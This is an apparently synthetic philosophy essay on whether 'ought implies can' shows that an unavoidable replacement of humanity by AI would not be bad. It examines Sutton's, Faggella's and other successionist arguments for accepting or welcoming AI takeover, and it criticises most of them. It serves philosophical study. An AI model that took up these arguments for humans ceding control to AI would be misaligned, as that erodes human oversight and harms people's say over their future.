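# "Ought implies can" and whether an unavoidable replacement of humanity by AI could still be bad

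## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that an agent has a duty to do something only if that agent can do it. People who think that AI will inevitably replace humanity sometimes rely on this principle. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a developer at one of the big AI companies who expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being, to leave humanity permanently disempowered and ruled by an AI. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point", and he could see no other outcome for humanity once it exists. He added that this was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

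The developer believes that nobody can now stop this future and that it is worse than another he can imagine. The question is whether he is entitled to hold both beliefs. One critic might say that a future with no alternative is neither good nor bad, and that he should accept it or even look forward to it. Another might say that if he thinks it so bad, he has a duty to stop it. Both critics move quickly between what people must do, what would be good or bad, and what it makes sense to feel.

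Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, believes the developer's combination of views is common in the industry. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people accept it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball, who published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), says he despises the view, so the description comes from an opponent. Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows the view.

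The leading AI companies are divided over handing power to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have spoken up for human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

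Whether anyone can in fact stop superintelligence is a question about technology and politics. The philosophical question begins from the supposition that nobody can.

### Duty, value and fit

Suppose an earthquake destroys a village, and nobody could have foreseen or prevented it. Nobody had a duty to prevent it, which is a deontic claim, one about what is required, permitted or forbidden. The deaths were terrible, which is an evaluative claim, one about what is good, bad, better or worse, whether or not anyone can act on it. The survivors' grief is a fitting attitude, one that its object merits, as danger merits fear. Most people would say all of this without sensing a contradiction, and anyone who thinks the AI developer is confused has to explain how his case differs.

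The philosopher Selim Berker has examined what separates these families of concepts. One difference that Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, describes is that goodness and badness come in degrees while requirement and prohibition do not. One outcome can be somewhat bad and another very bad, but no act is "more required" than another. The developer makes use of such degrees when he places disempowerment below the future he would prefer and above extinction. (To prefer something is not always to judge it better, but his remark that disempowerment would be much better than everyone's death is plainly a value judgement.)

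Berker also points out that although bad is the opposite of good, a thing can be neither. "Permitted" and "forbidden" leave no such middle ground, since any act that is not forbidden is permitted. So showing that a future is not bad does not show that it is good.

Whether an act is required or permitted depends partly on what else the agent could do. Berker holds that goodness and badness do not depend on alternatives in this way, and this is the difference that bears most directly on inevitability. If a rescuer pulls one of two drowning swimmers out of the water and the other dies, that death is bad whether or not there was time to save both. But the rescuer acted wrongly in leaving the second swimmer only if there was time to save both.

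Berker rejects the view that duties concern what people can control and values do not. He argues that there can be things a person ought to believe, even though nobody chooses beliefs at will. If he is right, "ought implies can" does not follow from the definition of a deontic claim and needs a separate defence.

Berker says that most contemporary philosophers treat fit as a kind of duty or value, but he argues that it is neither. This matters because people cannot start or stop grieving at will. If fitting grief were grief that a person has a duty to feel, "ought implies can" might mean that grief is not fitting for anyone unable to feel it. But if fit depends on what the object merits, a person's inability to grieve does not affect whether grief is fitting.

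The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes fittingness as the relation between a response and an object that merits, or is worthy of, that response. To show how this differs from usefulness, the entry adapts an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp in which an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to value the mud, if you can, but the mud is still worthless, so valuing it would be useful without being fitting.

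Conversely, an emotion can be appropriate even when it is useless. The Prindle Institute's *Can Emotions Be Wrong?*, a short essay for general readers, discusses the advice not to cry over spilt milk. It grants that sadness about other people's suffering may be useless when we cannot relieve it, but argues that the sadness is still appropriate because feeling it is part of being a good friend or citizen. Our lack of direct control over feelings is no objection, the essay argues, because we don't directly control our beliefs either, and beliefs can be mistaken.

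A rescue worker who feels nothing for two days after an earthquake may save more lives than a colleague in tears. That is a good reason to want the numbness, but it is not evidence that the deaths did not matter. Similarly, "there is no use grieving over what nobody can stop" could be sound advice to an AI developer whether or not the future he expects is worth grieving over.

Whether a feeling is morally wrong is a separate question from whether it fits its object. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold, according to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that a racist joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. They call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that a feeling does not fit because it is wrong to feel it. Someone might think it wrong to spread despair about AI, for instance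 because despair discourages people who could still do some good, but that would leave open whether despair fits.

An attitude may also fit one person and not another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, shame over a shameful act fits only the person who did it, and perhaps those close to that person. Some feelings might therefore fit a developer who helped build the successors, the AI systems that replace humanity, but not a bystander.

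### "Ought implies can"

Peter Vranas's *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007) defends an exact version of the principle, on which an agent who has a duty at a given time to do something also has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. This is supposed to follow from the concepts involved, just as "Smith is my uncle" entails that Smith is male. The duties are objective, which means that they depend on the facts and not on what the agent has reason to believe. They are also pro tanto, which means that some reason supports them, though weightier reasons may count against them.

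Vranas defines ability as having the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity as being in a situation that allows the agent to use them. A chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually beats her, but she has no opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. She needs to know how to play, though she need not know that she can win. Vranas deliberately does not count psychological reluctance as a lack of ability. A woman who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to do it in his sense. By the same standard, company directors who could order a halt to AI development but cannot bring themselves to do so are able to halt it.

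Duties and abilities also change over time. In Vranas's example, in the morning you are still able to keep an evening appointment, but you miss a flight at noon and by the afternoon you no longer can. The principle implies that your duty has lapsed by the afternoon, but not that you had no duty in the morning.

If O stands for "this agent now has a duty to do this" and C for "this agent can now do this", the principle is

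O → C

and its contrapositive, which is logically equivalent, is

not-C → not-O.

The form of "ought implies can" that matters for inevitability is its contrapositive, that an agent who cannot prevent something has no duty to prevent it. Neither form contains a term for good or bad, or for what merits grief.

Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, collects the main passages and finds rather few, and no argument for the principle in any of them. In several, Kant reasons from duty to ability. He takes it as given that the moral law commands us to become better people, and concludes that we must be able to. An argument from inevitability goes the other way, from inability to the absence of a duty. Both directions are valid, so someone certain that humanity has a duty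 to prevent its own replacement could use the same principle to conclude that prevention must be possible. The principle rules out accepting both that the duty exists and that nobody can fulfil it, but it does not settle which claim to reject. Some philosophers, whom Vranas sets out to answer, would reject neither, because they think a duty can remain after the ability to perform it is gone.

An "ought" can say only that something would be better, without stating a duty. The paper *'Ought Implies Can': Not So Pragmatic After All* describes this ideal "ought". Its examples include "People ought to be able to live forever" and "Humans should never have existed", which make sense although nobody can bring either about. Vranas treats "everyone ought to be happy" the same way. The "ought" in "ought implies can" is the deliberative one, used to answer an agent's question about what to do.

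Claims about duty and claims about what would be best are easy to confuse in writing about AI. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman titled a November 2026 company statement *People must remain in control of the future*. If the title states a duty and nobody can keep people in control, then "ought implies can" makes it false, but it could still be true if it states what would be best. Altman and Brockman go on to call for deliberate choices about what kind of world to build, so they evidently assume that there are choices left to make.

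### "Replacement" and "unavoidable"

"Replacement" can mean that humanity dies out and AI systems remain, or that people live on, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose control over their future. Teslo distinguishes the two. She cites the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis for the view that humanity might fulfil its purpose by creating successors and disappearing. She contrasts this with "handoverism", the hope that humanity survives and entrusts its direction to a benevolent AI. The developer she quotes expects loss of control and dreads extinction, so an argument that reconciled him to losing control might not help him accept extinction.

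Permanence is part of the meaning in both cases. Mowshowitz remarks that people already leave some decisions to AI systems, as he does when an AI agent writes code for him. He can end the session and take the decisions back, but humanity could not do so after a replacement.

In the strict sense, an outcome is "unavoidable" if no agent, alone or together with others, can now prevent it. People often use the word in a weaker sense. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), Ben Rhodes describes AI companies saying that only the government can slow them down, the government saying that the market will set the pace, and both saying that a race with China leaves them no choice. Each statement could be true of the party making it, but an agreement among the parties might still stop the race. Teslo, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, says that some people in San Francisco feel that they cannot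 stop on their own and want an outside force to stop them, so they do not seem to believe that such a force is impossible.

A prediction that nobody will stop AI is weaker still, because people often fail to do what they can do. The developer's phrase "at this point" also suggests that someone could have stopped superintelligence earlier. If so, losing the duty to stop it now would not excuse anyone who neglected that duty when they had it.

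### Four inferences

From the premise that replacement is unavoidable, people may draw any of these conclusions:

1. Nobody has a duty to prevent it.
2. It is not bad.
3. Grief and protest are out of place.
4. We should welcome it.

Each needs its own argument, because each requires something besides the premise.

The conclusion about duty follows if "ought implies can" is true and replacement is unavoidable in the strict sense. If replacement is unavoidable only for each company or government acting alone, it follows at most that none of them has a duty to prevent it alone. They might still have a duty to try to act together. Duties other than prevention could also apply. A developer who cannot prevent superintelligence can still resign, and his inability to stop everyone else doesn't settle whether he ought to.

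The conclusion that replacement is not bad requires a premise connecting badness with alternatives, such as that an outcome is bad only if a better one was possible. "Ought implies can" provides no such premise. The earthquake looks like a counterexample to any premise of this kind. A defender might reply that calling the earthquake bad involves comparing it with a night without one, and might then ask whether that comparison makes sense if such a night was never possible.

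There are two ways to argue that grief is out of place. The first draws on the philosopher Franz Brentano's view, adopted in a Prindle Institute article, that it is correct to love what is good and hate what is bad. If replacement were not bad, grief over it would then be a mistake. This argument is only as strong as the case that replacement is not bad. The second argument is that grief changes nothing, but this bears on whether grief is useful, not on whether it is fitting. Protest needs separate treatment because it is an action as well as an expression of feeling. People can protest against what they cannot prevent, so "ought implies can" does not by itself remove a duty to protest, if there is one.

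The most demanding position is that people should welcome replacement, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton has come close to saying. Even if replacement were not bad, it might be neutral, and then there would be no reason to celebrate it. "Should" also has three possible meanings here. It may mean that replacement deserves to be welcomed, which requires an argument that the future with the successors in it would be good. It may mean that people would be happier if they welcomed replacement, which could be true even if it were a catastrophe. Or it may mean that people have a duty to welcome it, in which case "ought implies can" applies to welcoming it too, and those who cannot make themselves feel that way, now or over time, have no duty to do so.

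## The view that an unavoidable replacement should be accepted or welcomed

Richard Sutton calls humanity's succession by AI inevitable and encourages people to think positively about it. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. He explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*.

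Sutton's case for inevitability has four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they will go past human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and Patel accepted the steps and the conclusion.

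The conclusion covers more than replacement by AI, because augmented humans would also count as successors. It also does not establish that replacement is strictly unavoidable. Humanity's lack of agreement is a reason to expect that people won't stop superintelligence, but it does not prove that they couldn't.

Sutton told Patel that succession could have "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes", so he does not infer that the future must be good because it is inevitable. He said he was trying to be realistic and to ask how we should feel about it, and then gave several reasons for feeling positive.

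People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and Sutton thinks building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe instead of the human one. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which spreads by replication. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. By contrast, Sutton sees an AI as a designed thing that its makers understand and can alter, and that can design further AIs. He counts this as one of the "four great stages of the universe" and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about.

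Sutton also appeals to kinship. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring whose achievements we celebrate or as strangers who horrify us, though he finds it puzzling that anyone could choose something people feel so strongly about. He thinks humanity's record is poor, and he is more open to change because he considers the present situation "pretty bad".

None of these reasons depends on succession being inevitable. If governments could sign a treaty tomorrow that would reliably stop superintelligence, building it would still be a feat of self-understanding and, on Sutton's account, a new stage of the universe, and humanity's record would be no better. Anyone convinced by these reasons should therefore hope the governments don't sign. If instead succession were certain, but the successors were going to treat people as cruelly as people have often treated animals, the four steps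 would be as sound as before, but the builders would have little reason to be proud.

Patel similarly worried that regarding AIs as kin doesn't settle whether we should be comfortable with them, because Nazis were humans too and we would hate to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He compared AI to the Russian Revolution, when someone unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was coming. He suggested giving AIs robust values, as parents try to do with their children.

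Sutton doubted that there are universal values on which everyone can agree, but he wanted change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession will happen whatever anyone wants, it is not voluntary for people who would refuse it, which counts against it by Sutton's own standard.

Sutton comes closest to relying on inevitability when he talks about control. He observes that most people have no say over who controls atom bombs, and says nobody should feel entitled to have the future go their way. He thinks it is more appropriate to work on goals closer to home, such as our families. That may be good advice about where to direct our efforts, but a mother who focuses on her children because she can't influence nuclear policy can still think a nuclear war would be terrible.

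### Wanting a successor whether or not one is coming

Some people think that AI ought to replace humanity even if humanity could prevent it. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports on an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 about the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that we would want it to replace us. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He said that the flame may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be its best carrier. He suggested that if AI could spread it much further and create forms of value that we cannot imagine, we should let it.

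Faggella's question assumes that people have some choice. So does the belief that Samuel attributes to his movement, that it would be wrong to keep superior AIs down or even to align them with human values. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads Faggella as saying that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Such a duty would have little point if humanity would lose its place either way.

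At drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was okay if humans did not survive. He reasoned that AIs have learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit will live on. He sounds as calm as the developer who spoke to Teslo, but his reason is that he thinks something valuable will survive, rather than that nobody can stop what is coming.

Sutton has given the same kind of reason as the researcher. In an October 2025 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He began his answer by saying he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". If that is a good reason to be at peace, it is equally good whether or not anyone could stop the AIs.

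Because Faggella judges successors by merit, he could also condemn a replacement that nobody can prevent. The notes to his interview *Richard Ngo* say his podcast series is about the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", which implies that others would not deserve to. His interview *Martin Rees*, with the British cosmologist, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". If the AIs that take over feel nothing, the flame will have gone out, and the fact that this was unavoidable would not console Faggella.

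Sutton argues that some succession will happen, and Faggella argues that a worthy successor would be desirable. Even together, these claims don't imply that the successor we get will be worthy. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay hostile to the movement, argues that its supporters often move from claiming that "some form of succession could be desirable" to claiming that "the forms likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good".

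The likely forms also differ greatly. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over but want to become those posthumans themselves, through radical enhancement or by uploading their minds to computers. Many of them strongly oppose AIs that would simply displace us. Torres rejects both futures and thinks the first would end in the extinction of our species anyway. But someone who hopes for the first and dreads the second cannot tell from Sutton's four steps which to expect, since his phrase "digital intelligence or augmented humans" covers both.

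Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) rely more on inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that someone will inevitably build AI agents that take over entire jobs, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist workers. They write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to ...". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago takes their message to be that if you can't beat them, you might as well join them.

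People could easily apply the same reasoning to replacing humanity, though that is not the same as automating all work. They would still need a premise about whether replacement would be good or bad. If only the date is open, someone who expects replacement to be wonderful has a reason to hurry it, while someone who expects it to be terrible has a reason to delay it, because each year of delay is another year in which people are alive and in charge.

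### Spinoza on necessity and sadness

An older tradition does give inevitability a direct role in how we should feel. The seventeenth-century philosopher Benedict de Spinoza believed that everything happens necessarily. In Part V of *The Ethics*, he claims that the more we understand things as necessary, the less our emotions control us. He observes that the pain of losing something good lessens as soon as the person who lost it sees that nothing could have preserved it. Similarly, nobody pities a baby for being unable to walk or talk, but Spinoza says that if most people were born full-grown, everyone would pity the few born as babies.

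His explanation is that we feel most strongly about a thing when we regard it as free, by which he means that we don't know what caused it. When an emotion has many causes, we also feel it less strongly towards each of them. Someone who blames a single chief executive for the end of human rule may hate him intensely. If she comes to see him as one link in a long chain that includes his competitors, his investors and the history of computing, she will probably hate him less.

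A defender of acceptance could go further and argue that sadness at a loss depends on the thought that things could have gone otherwise. If replacement is unavoidable, that thought is false. On this view, the sadness is a kind of mistake, and a person who fully understood the situation would not feel it.

Spinoza thought everything was unavoidable, but he still called some things bad. In Part IV of the *Ethics*, he says that good and bad are not qualities that things have in themselves, since the same music can be good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner and neither for someone who is deaf. But he keeps both words, and he defines evil as whatever we certainly know hinders us from attaining some good. A permanent loss of control over their future would hinder people from attaining many goods, even if the loss were unavoidable.

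He also did not think that turning into something greater is always an improvement for the thing that changes. He remarks that a horse would be destroyed just as completely by becoming a man as by becoming an insect.

A follower of Spinoza could object that Spinoza also identifies our knowledge of good and evil with our awareness of pleasure and pain. If understanding takes away the pain, perhaps it takes away the evil too. But Spinoza describes people who fear "an evil which will certainly come" and stop being afraid because they hear false news, even though the evil is still coming.

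He also holds that, other things being equal, we feel more strongly about what we regard as free than about what we regard as necessary, and more strongly about what we regard as necessary than about what we regard as merely possible. This makes the effect of believing in inevitability hard to predict. Learning that replacement is unavoidable might calm someone who was furious with the AI companies, but it might terrify someone who had assumed that it would probably never happen.

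The example of the babies is also weaker than it looks. Spinoza says that people would pity babies if nearly everyone else were born full-grown. But he thinks everything is necessary, so those few babies would be as necessary as babies are now. The pity seems to depend on how unusual babies are, not on whether they could have been otherwise. Babies also grow up, so their condition is a poor comparison for a permanent loss. Death is a closer comparison, and people mourn the dead even though everyone has to die.

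Spinoza may well be right that understanding why a loss had to happen often makes it easier for people to bear, but this understanding doesn't make the loss any smaller.

### Whether a judgement that guides no choice is idle

Another argument for acceptance starts from the purpose of value judgements. A driver who learns that the bridge ahead has collapsed can use the judgement that driving on would be bad, because she can brake. But if replacement is unavoidable, calling it bad guides no choice, and if guiding choice is the only purpose of value judgements, we may as well drop this one. Spinoza lends the argument some support, since he keeps the words "good" and "bad" for their usefulness in helping us hold in view a model of human nature that we can try to approach. One might say that the words lose their use when nobody can get any closer to the model.

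Evaluation is sometimes a waste of time. A chess player with only one legal move gains nothing by wondering whether it is a good one, so she should play it and save her time for later.

But the position after her forced move may still be a losing one, and she will want to know that if her opponent offers a draw. The lack of choice does not improve her position. More generally, a judgement can be true even if it is useless. The Black Death was bad, although hardly any decision today depends on whether it was.

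If the judgment that replacement is bad is idle because nobody can act on it, then the judgment that replacement is good is idle too. The argument therefore also gives no reason to welcome replacement rather than lament it, and anyone who relies on it has to give up Sutton's pride as well as other people's dismay.

The judgement can still guide action as long as more than one version of replacement is possible. People might live on in comfort or die out, the successors might or might not be conscious, and they might take over in ten years or in a hundred. Sutton himself says that we should try to make the future good, which would be pointless if nobody could affect it.

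Suppose a woman rates four possible futures. She gives 10 to one in which humanity keeps control, 6 to one in which AIs rule but people still run their own towns, 3 to one in which people are comfortable but have no say in anything, and 0 to extinction with nothing conscious left. The numbers show only the order and rough distances. She then learns that the future worth 10 is impossible. She still has reason to work for the one worth 6 and against the one worth 3, because she thinks it bad for people to lose control over their lives. That is also why she rated the second future below the first. If she now says that the drop from 10 to 6 is no loss, she has to explain why the drop from 6 to 3 is one, since people lose control in both.

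A defender of the idleness argument can answer that choosing requires only comparisons. To pick the future worth 6 over the one worth 3, she has to think it better, but she doesn't have to call either one bad. This is correct, and it saves part of the argument, because she could stop calling replacement bad and still make all the same choices. But she can't keep her reasons for those choices while denying that replacement is worse than humanity's keeping control. One can still dispute whether being worse than something impossible is enough to make a future bad, and the idleness argument doesn't help settle that.

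### Distress that changes nothing

The most familiar argument for acceptance is practical. Distress is unpleasant, and distress about something unavoidable prevents nothing, so it only adds to the harm. If L stands for what humanity loses through replacement and D for the distress people feel about it, the total cost is

L + D.

If replacement is unavoidable, nobody can prevent the loss, but people can reduce their distress about it, so they should. This is probably good advice for many people. Parents who spend ten years too frightened of AI to enjoy their children lose those years in addition to whatever they lose later.

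The argument cannot show that replacement is not bad, because L is part of the sum. Anyone who says that distress adds to the harm has already counted replacement as a harm. The argument does support the claim that distress is itself harmful, but a harmful feeling may still be a fitting response to its object.

Spinoza explains the harm more exactly. He writes that an emotion is hurtful only "in so far as it hinders the mind from being able to think". By that standard, panic is bad, but worry is not if the person can still think clearly. He recommends often calling to mind the ordinary dangers of life and the ways of overcoming them. He also recommends attending to what is good in each thing, so that pleasure moves us to act. Sutton's encouragement to think positively could be sound advice of this sort, and people can follow it without changing their minds about which outcomes are bad.

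The distress may also affect the outcome. If several versions of replacement are possible, L is not fixed, and some people will work for a better version because the worse ones upset them. Reducing D could then increase L.

Comfort can also make people less careful about what they believe. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that many people who build AI want to see themselves as heroes but know the arguments that their work is dangerous, and that the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad in itself. Its hypothesis is that stories in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable spread because they relieve this tension, whether or not they are true. Its evidence is quotations from people who tell such stories, which show that the stories exist but not why they spread. One commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their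 arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. The commenter has a point, because a belief can be both comforting and true. Anyone relieved by the idea that replacement is inevitable has a reason to check the arguments again, but not yet a reason to reject them.

Even if all distress about replacement were useless, that would be a reason to feel less of it, which people can do without welcoming the replacement. The argument that they should also be glad, because gladness is pleasant and makes the outcome less bad overall, would equally imply that they should look forward to an asteroid that was certain to kill everyone next year.

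## The view that there may be no duty to prevent replacement and still be a loss

Someone who believes that replacement is both unavoidable and terrible might still say that it ought not to happen. If "ought" always implies "can", this is a mistake. But the speaker may be using the ideal "ought", a sense that moral philosophers noticed long ago and that states no duty.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick separates a narrow sense of "ought" from a wider one. In the narrow sense, people ought to do only what they could bring about by willing it, and Sidgwick says he cannot conceive that he ought to do something he judges he can't do. In the wider sense, he sometimes judges that he ought to know what a wiser man would know in his place, or feel as a better man would feel, although no effort of will could directly produce the knowledge or the feeling. He also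 uses the wider sense when he judges that his country's laws ought to be different, without implying that any one person could change them by a single act of will.

Sidgwick holds that people can be right or wrong about what ought to be in both senses, so those who use the wider sense are not merely voicing a wish. He also connects the wider sense with action, because he thinks a person ought, in the strict sense, to imitate the ideal as far as possible.

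His examples involve a weaker kind of inability than unavoidable replacement does, however. Millions of citizens together can rewrite a constitution that one citizen cannot, and a man who cannot feel grateful this afternoon may become more grateful over the years. If replacement is strictly unavoidable, people cannot prevent it by acting together or by starting early.

G. E. Moore (1922), in *The Nature of Moral Philosophy*, makes a similar distinction by comparing two of the Ten Commandments, those against stealing and coveting. Thieves could usually have chosen not to steal, but Moore thinks most covetous desires arise whether or not the person wants them. Those who say nobody ought to covet don't believe every covetous desire was avoidable, so they cannot be using the "ought" that implies "can". He takes them to mean that avoiding the desire would have been a duty if the person had been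 able to avoid it.

Moore distinguishes a "rule of duty", which states an actual duty, from an "ideal rule", which states what would be a duty if it were in our power. For example, doing good to people who hate you can be a duty, but if love is a feeling, loving them can only be an ideal.

As an ideal rule, "humanity ought not to let AI replace it" means that preventing replacement would be our duty if we could do it. This can be true even if nobody can, but it does not follow that replacement would be a loss. A man who promised to go to a party but is ill in bed would have a duty to go if he were well, yet his absence may leave nobody worse off.

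Moore judges gains and losses by a separate idea, intrinsic value, which he does not regard as moral. It is the value a state of things would have if nothing further came of it. To find out whether life in England in some year of the next century will really be better than before, he suggests asking how good that year would be if it were the last year of life on the planet, so that we ignore everything it promises for later. He counts misery and physical evils as well as moral failings.

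We could judge a year under the successors the same way, by asking how good the lives of both the people and the successors are that year. Whether anyone could have prevented the successors from taking over is not a fact about how those lives go, so it doesn't change the answer. The test leaves out permanence, which is much of what people fear about replacement. To include it, we would have to judge the whole future instead of one year.

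### Aurelia and the sharks

Moore concludes that "ought" stands for two different ideas. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Darren Bradley, 2024) explains the same pattern with a single theory of how the word works. Bradley compares "ought" to "tall". Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so whether "Jordan is tall" is true depends on whom the speakers are comparing him with.

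Bradley adopts the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory that "ought" depends on which possibilities are live in the conversation and how they rank from best to worst. On this theory, to say that someone ought to do something is to say that they do it in the best of the live possibilities.

Which possibilities are live depends partly on why people are talking. Bradley distinguishes between expressing an ideal, deciding or advising what to do, and praising or blaming. The range of live possibilities is widest when people express an ideal, narrower when they praise or blame, and narrowest when they decide what to do.

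Bradley applies this to a case from the philosopher David Copp. A man is drowning, and Aurelia cannot rescue him because sharks would attack her on the way. When she is deciding what to do, the only relevant possibilities are things she can do, and none of them would save him. So in the deliberative sense, it is not true that she ought to save him. It is not true in the blaming sense either, because it isn't her fault that the sharks are there. Bradley makes an exception for people who are to blame for their own inability, such as a student who went to the movies instead of writing a paper. But Aurelia might still say, "I ought to save him, but can't get past the sharks." Bradley understands this as a true and regretful remark about the best possibility, which she can't bring about.

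An AI developer who is sure that nobody can stop superintelligence could speak in the same way. "I ought to stop it" would be false as an answer to the question of what to do next. It might be true as an accusation if he was to blame for helping to make superintelligence unstoppable. "Humanity ought to stay in charge" could be true as an ideal, whatever he did.

Bradley mentions that speakers can also change the ranking, for instance by switching from what is morally best to what is best for themselves, but he doesn't need this to explain his cases. It is better for the man to live than to drown, whether people are deciding, blaming or expressing an ideal. The sharks make it impossible for Aurelia to save him, but they don't make his death any less bad.

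Bradley warns philosophers against changing the set of live possibilities halfway through an argument. Someone makes this mistake if they reason that nobody can prevent replacement, so it is false that anyone ought to prevent it, and so it is false that things ought to go otherwise. The last step moves from a claim about what to do to a claim about what would be best.

In another of his examples, a storm is driving a ship towards France, the crew can't land anywhere else, and in the chaos nobody remembers the plan. The crew can still sensibly wonder whether they ought to land in France, meaning whether they had planned to. The answer could be yes or no, because the storm has no bearing on what they had planned.

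It is less clear how wide the range of possibilities should be when people express an ideal. In the best possibility, presumably, nobody is drowning, so Aurelia doesn't rescue anyone. Her remark is true only if we keep the drowning man and ignore the sharks. Similarly, whether humanity "ideally ought" to stay in charge may depend on whether we imagine human beings as foolish and quarrelsome as they are now or much wiser. It may be clearer to drop "ought" and say which future would be better.

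A common objection to theories like Bradley's is that they can't account for real disagreements. If one developer says "we ought to stop this" and another answers "no, because we can't", the theory seems to imply that they are talking past each other. Bradley discusses four replies and thinks there is some truth in all of them. Sometimes people are talking past each other. Sometimes they agree about the facts but want different things done. Sometimes they are arguing over how to use a word, as two people who know everyone's height might argue about whether Jordan counts as tall beside Sun Mingming, who is much taller. And sometimes, given the purpose of the conversation, one of them is wrong about which possibilities are live. For example, if both developers are trying to decide what to do, and only one thinks a treaty could still stop superintelligence, they disagree about what is possible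 and not just about how to use "ought".

### A ranking that has lost its best option

Suppose there are three possible futures, with these invented values:

| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| AI does not replace humanity | 100 |
| Caring successors replace humanity | 60 |
| Indifferent successors replace humanity | 10 |

Suppose also that people have a duty to bring about the best future they can. As long as all three are possible, their duty is to prevent replacement. If prevention becomes impossible, their duty is to secure the caring successors. That future is still worth 60, and it still falls short of the best one by

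100 − 60 = 40.

People no longer have a duty to make up the 40 points, because they can't. Their inability leaves them with fewer options, but it doesn't change how good or bad each option is.

The choice that remains may matter more than the lost choice of whether to prevent replacement. A future with caring successors is worth 60 − 10 = 50 points more than one with indifferent successors, so people who gave up after learning they could not prevent replacement would risk more than the 40 points they had already lost. But if the future with caring successors were worth only 20 points, people would already have lost 80 and could lose only 10 more.

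Someone who favours acceptance might object that the future with caring successors should score the full 100, because it is now the best future still possible. We can score it that way by adding 40 to every future, but then a future without replacement scores 140 and the gap is still 40. The gap disappears only if we leave the impossible future unscored, and whether an impossible future is a fair standard of comparison is a separate question.

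One can also dispute the assumption that people must always bring about the best future they can. Perhaps it is wrong to lie to the public or imprison rivals, even to get caring successors instead of indifferent ones. If so, the duty is to do the best one can by permissible means. Those means might not secure the 60 points, but the ranking of the futures would stay the same.

### Whether the inevitable is what ought to be

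One principle in deontic logic, the study of how statements about obligation and permission follow from one another, seems to imply approval of whatever is inevitable. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, accept that if something is settled at a certain time, then at that time it ought to be. Something is settled at a time if the history of the world up to then guarantees it. On this principle, if it is now settled that AI will replace humanity, then it now ought to be that AI replaces humanity.

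They arrive at this principle from a picture much like the example with the numbers. They rank all possible histories of the world, from beginning to end, and the ranking never changes. At first, some of the ideal histories are achievable. Events and people's actions later put them out of reach, but at every moment the duty is to bring about one of the best histories that remain. At a given time, something ought to be if it happens in all of the best remaining histories. Whatever is settled happens in every remaining history, including the best ones, so it ought to be.

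In the example with invented values, replacement happens in both remaining futures, so it "ought to be". Replacement would still be what ought to be if the caring successors also became impossible and only the future worth 10 remained. This "ought" does not express approval, because it applies even to the worst future when no other is possible.

Loewer and Belzer themselves give a much more disturbing example. It is now settled that Hitler murdered millions of Jews in the 1940s, so their principle implies that it now ought to be the case that he did. They admit that this sounds odd, but they reply that it does not follow that in the 1930s it ought to have been the case that he would murder them, or that we cannot blame him now.

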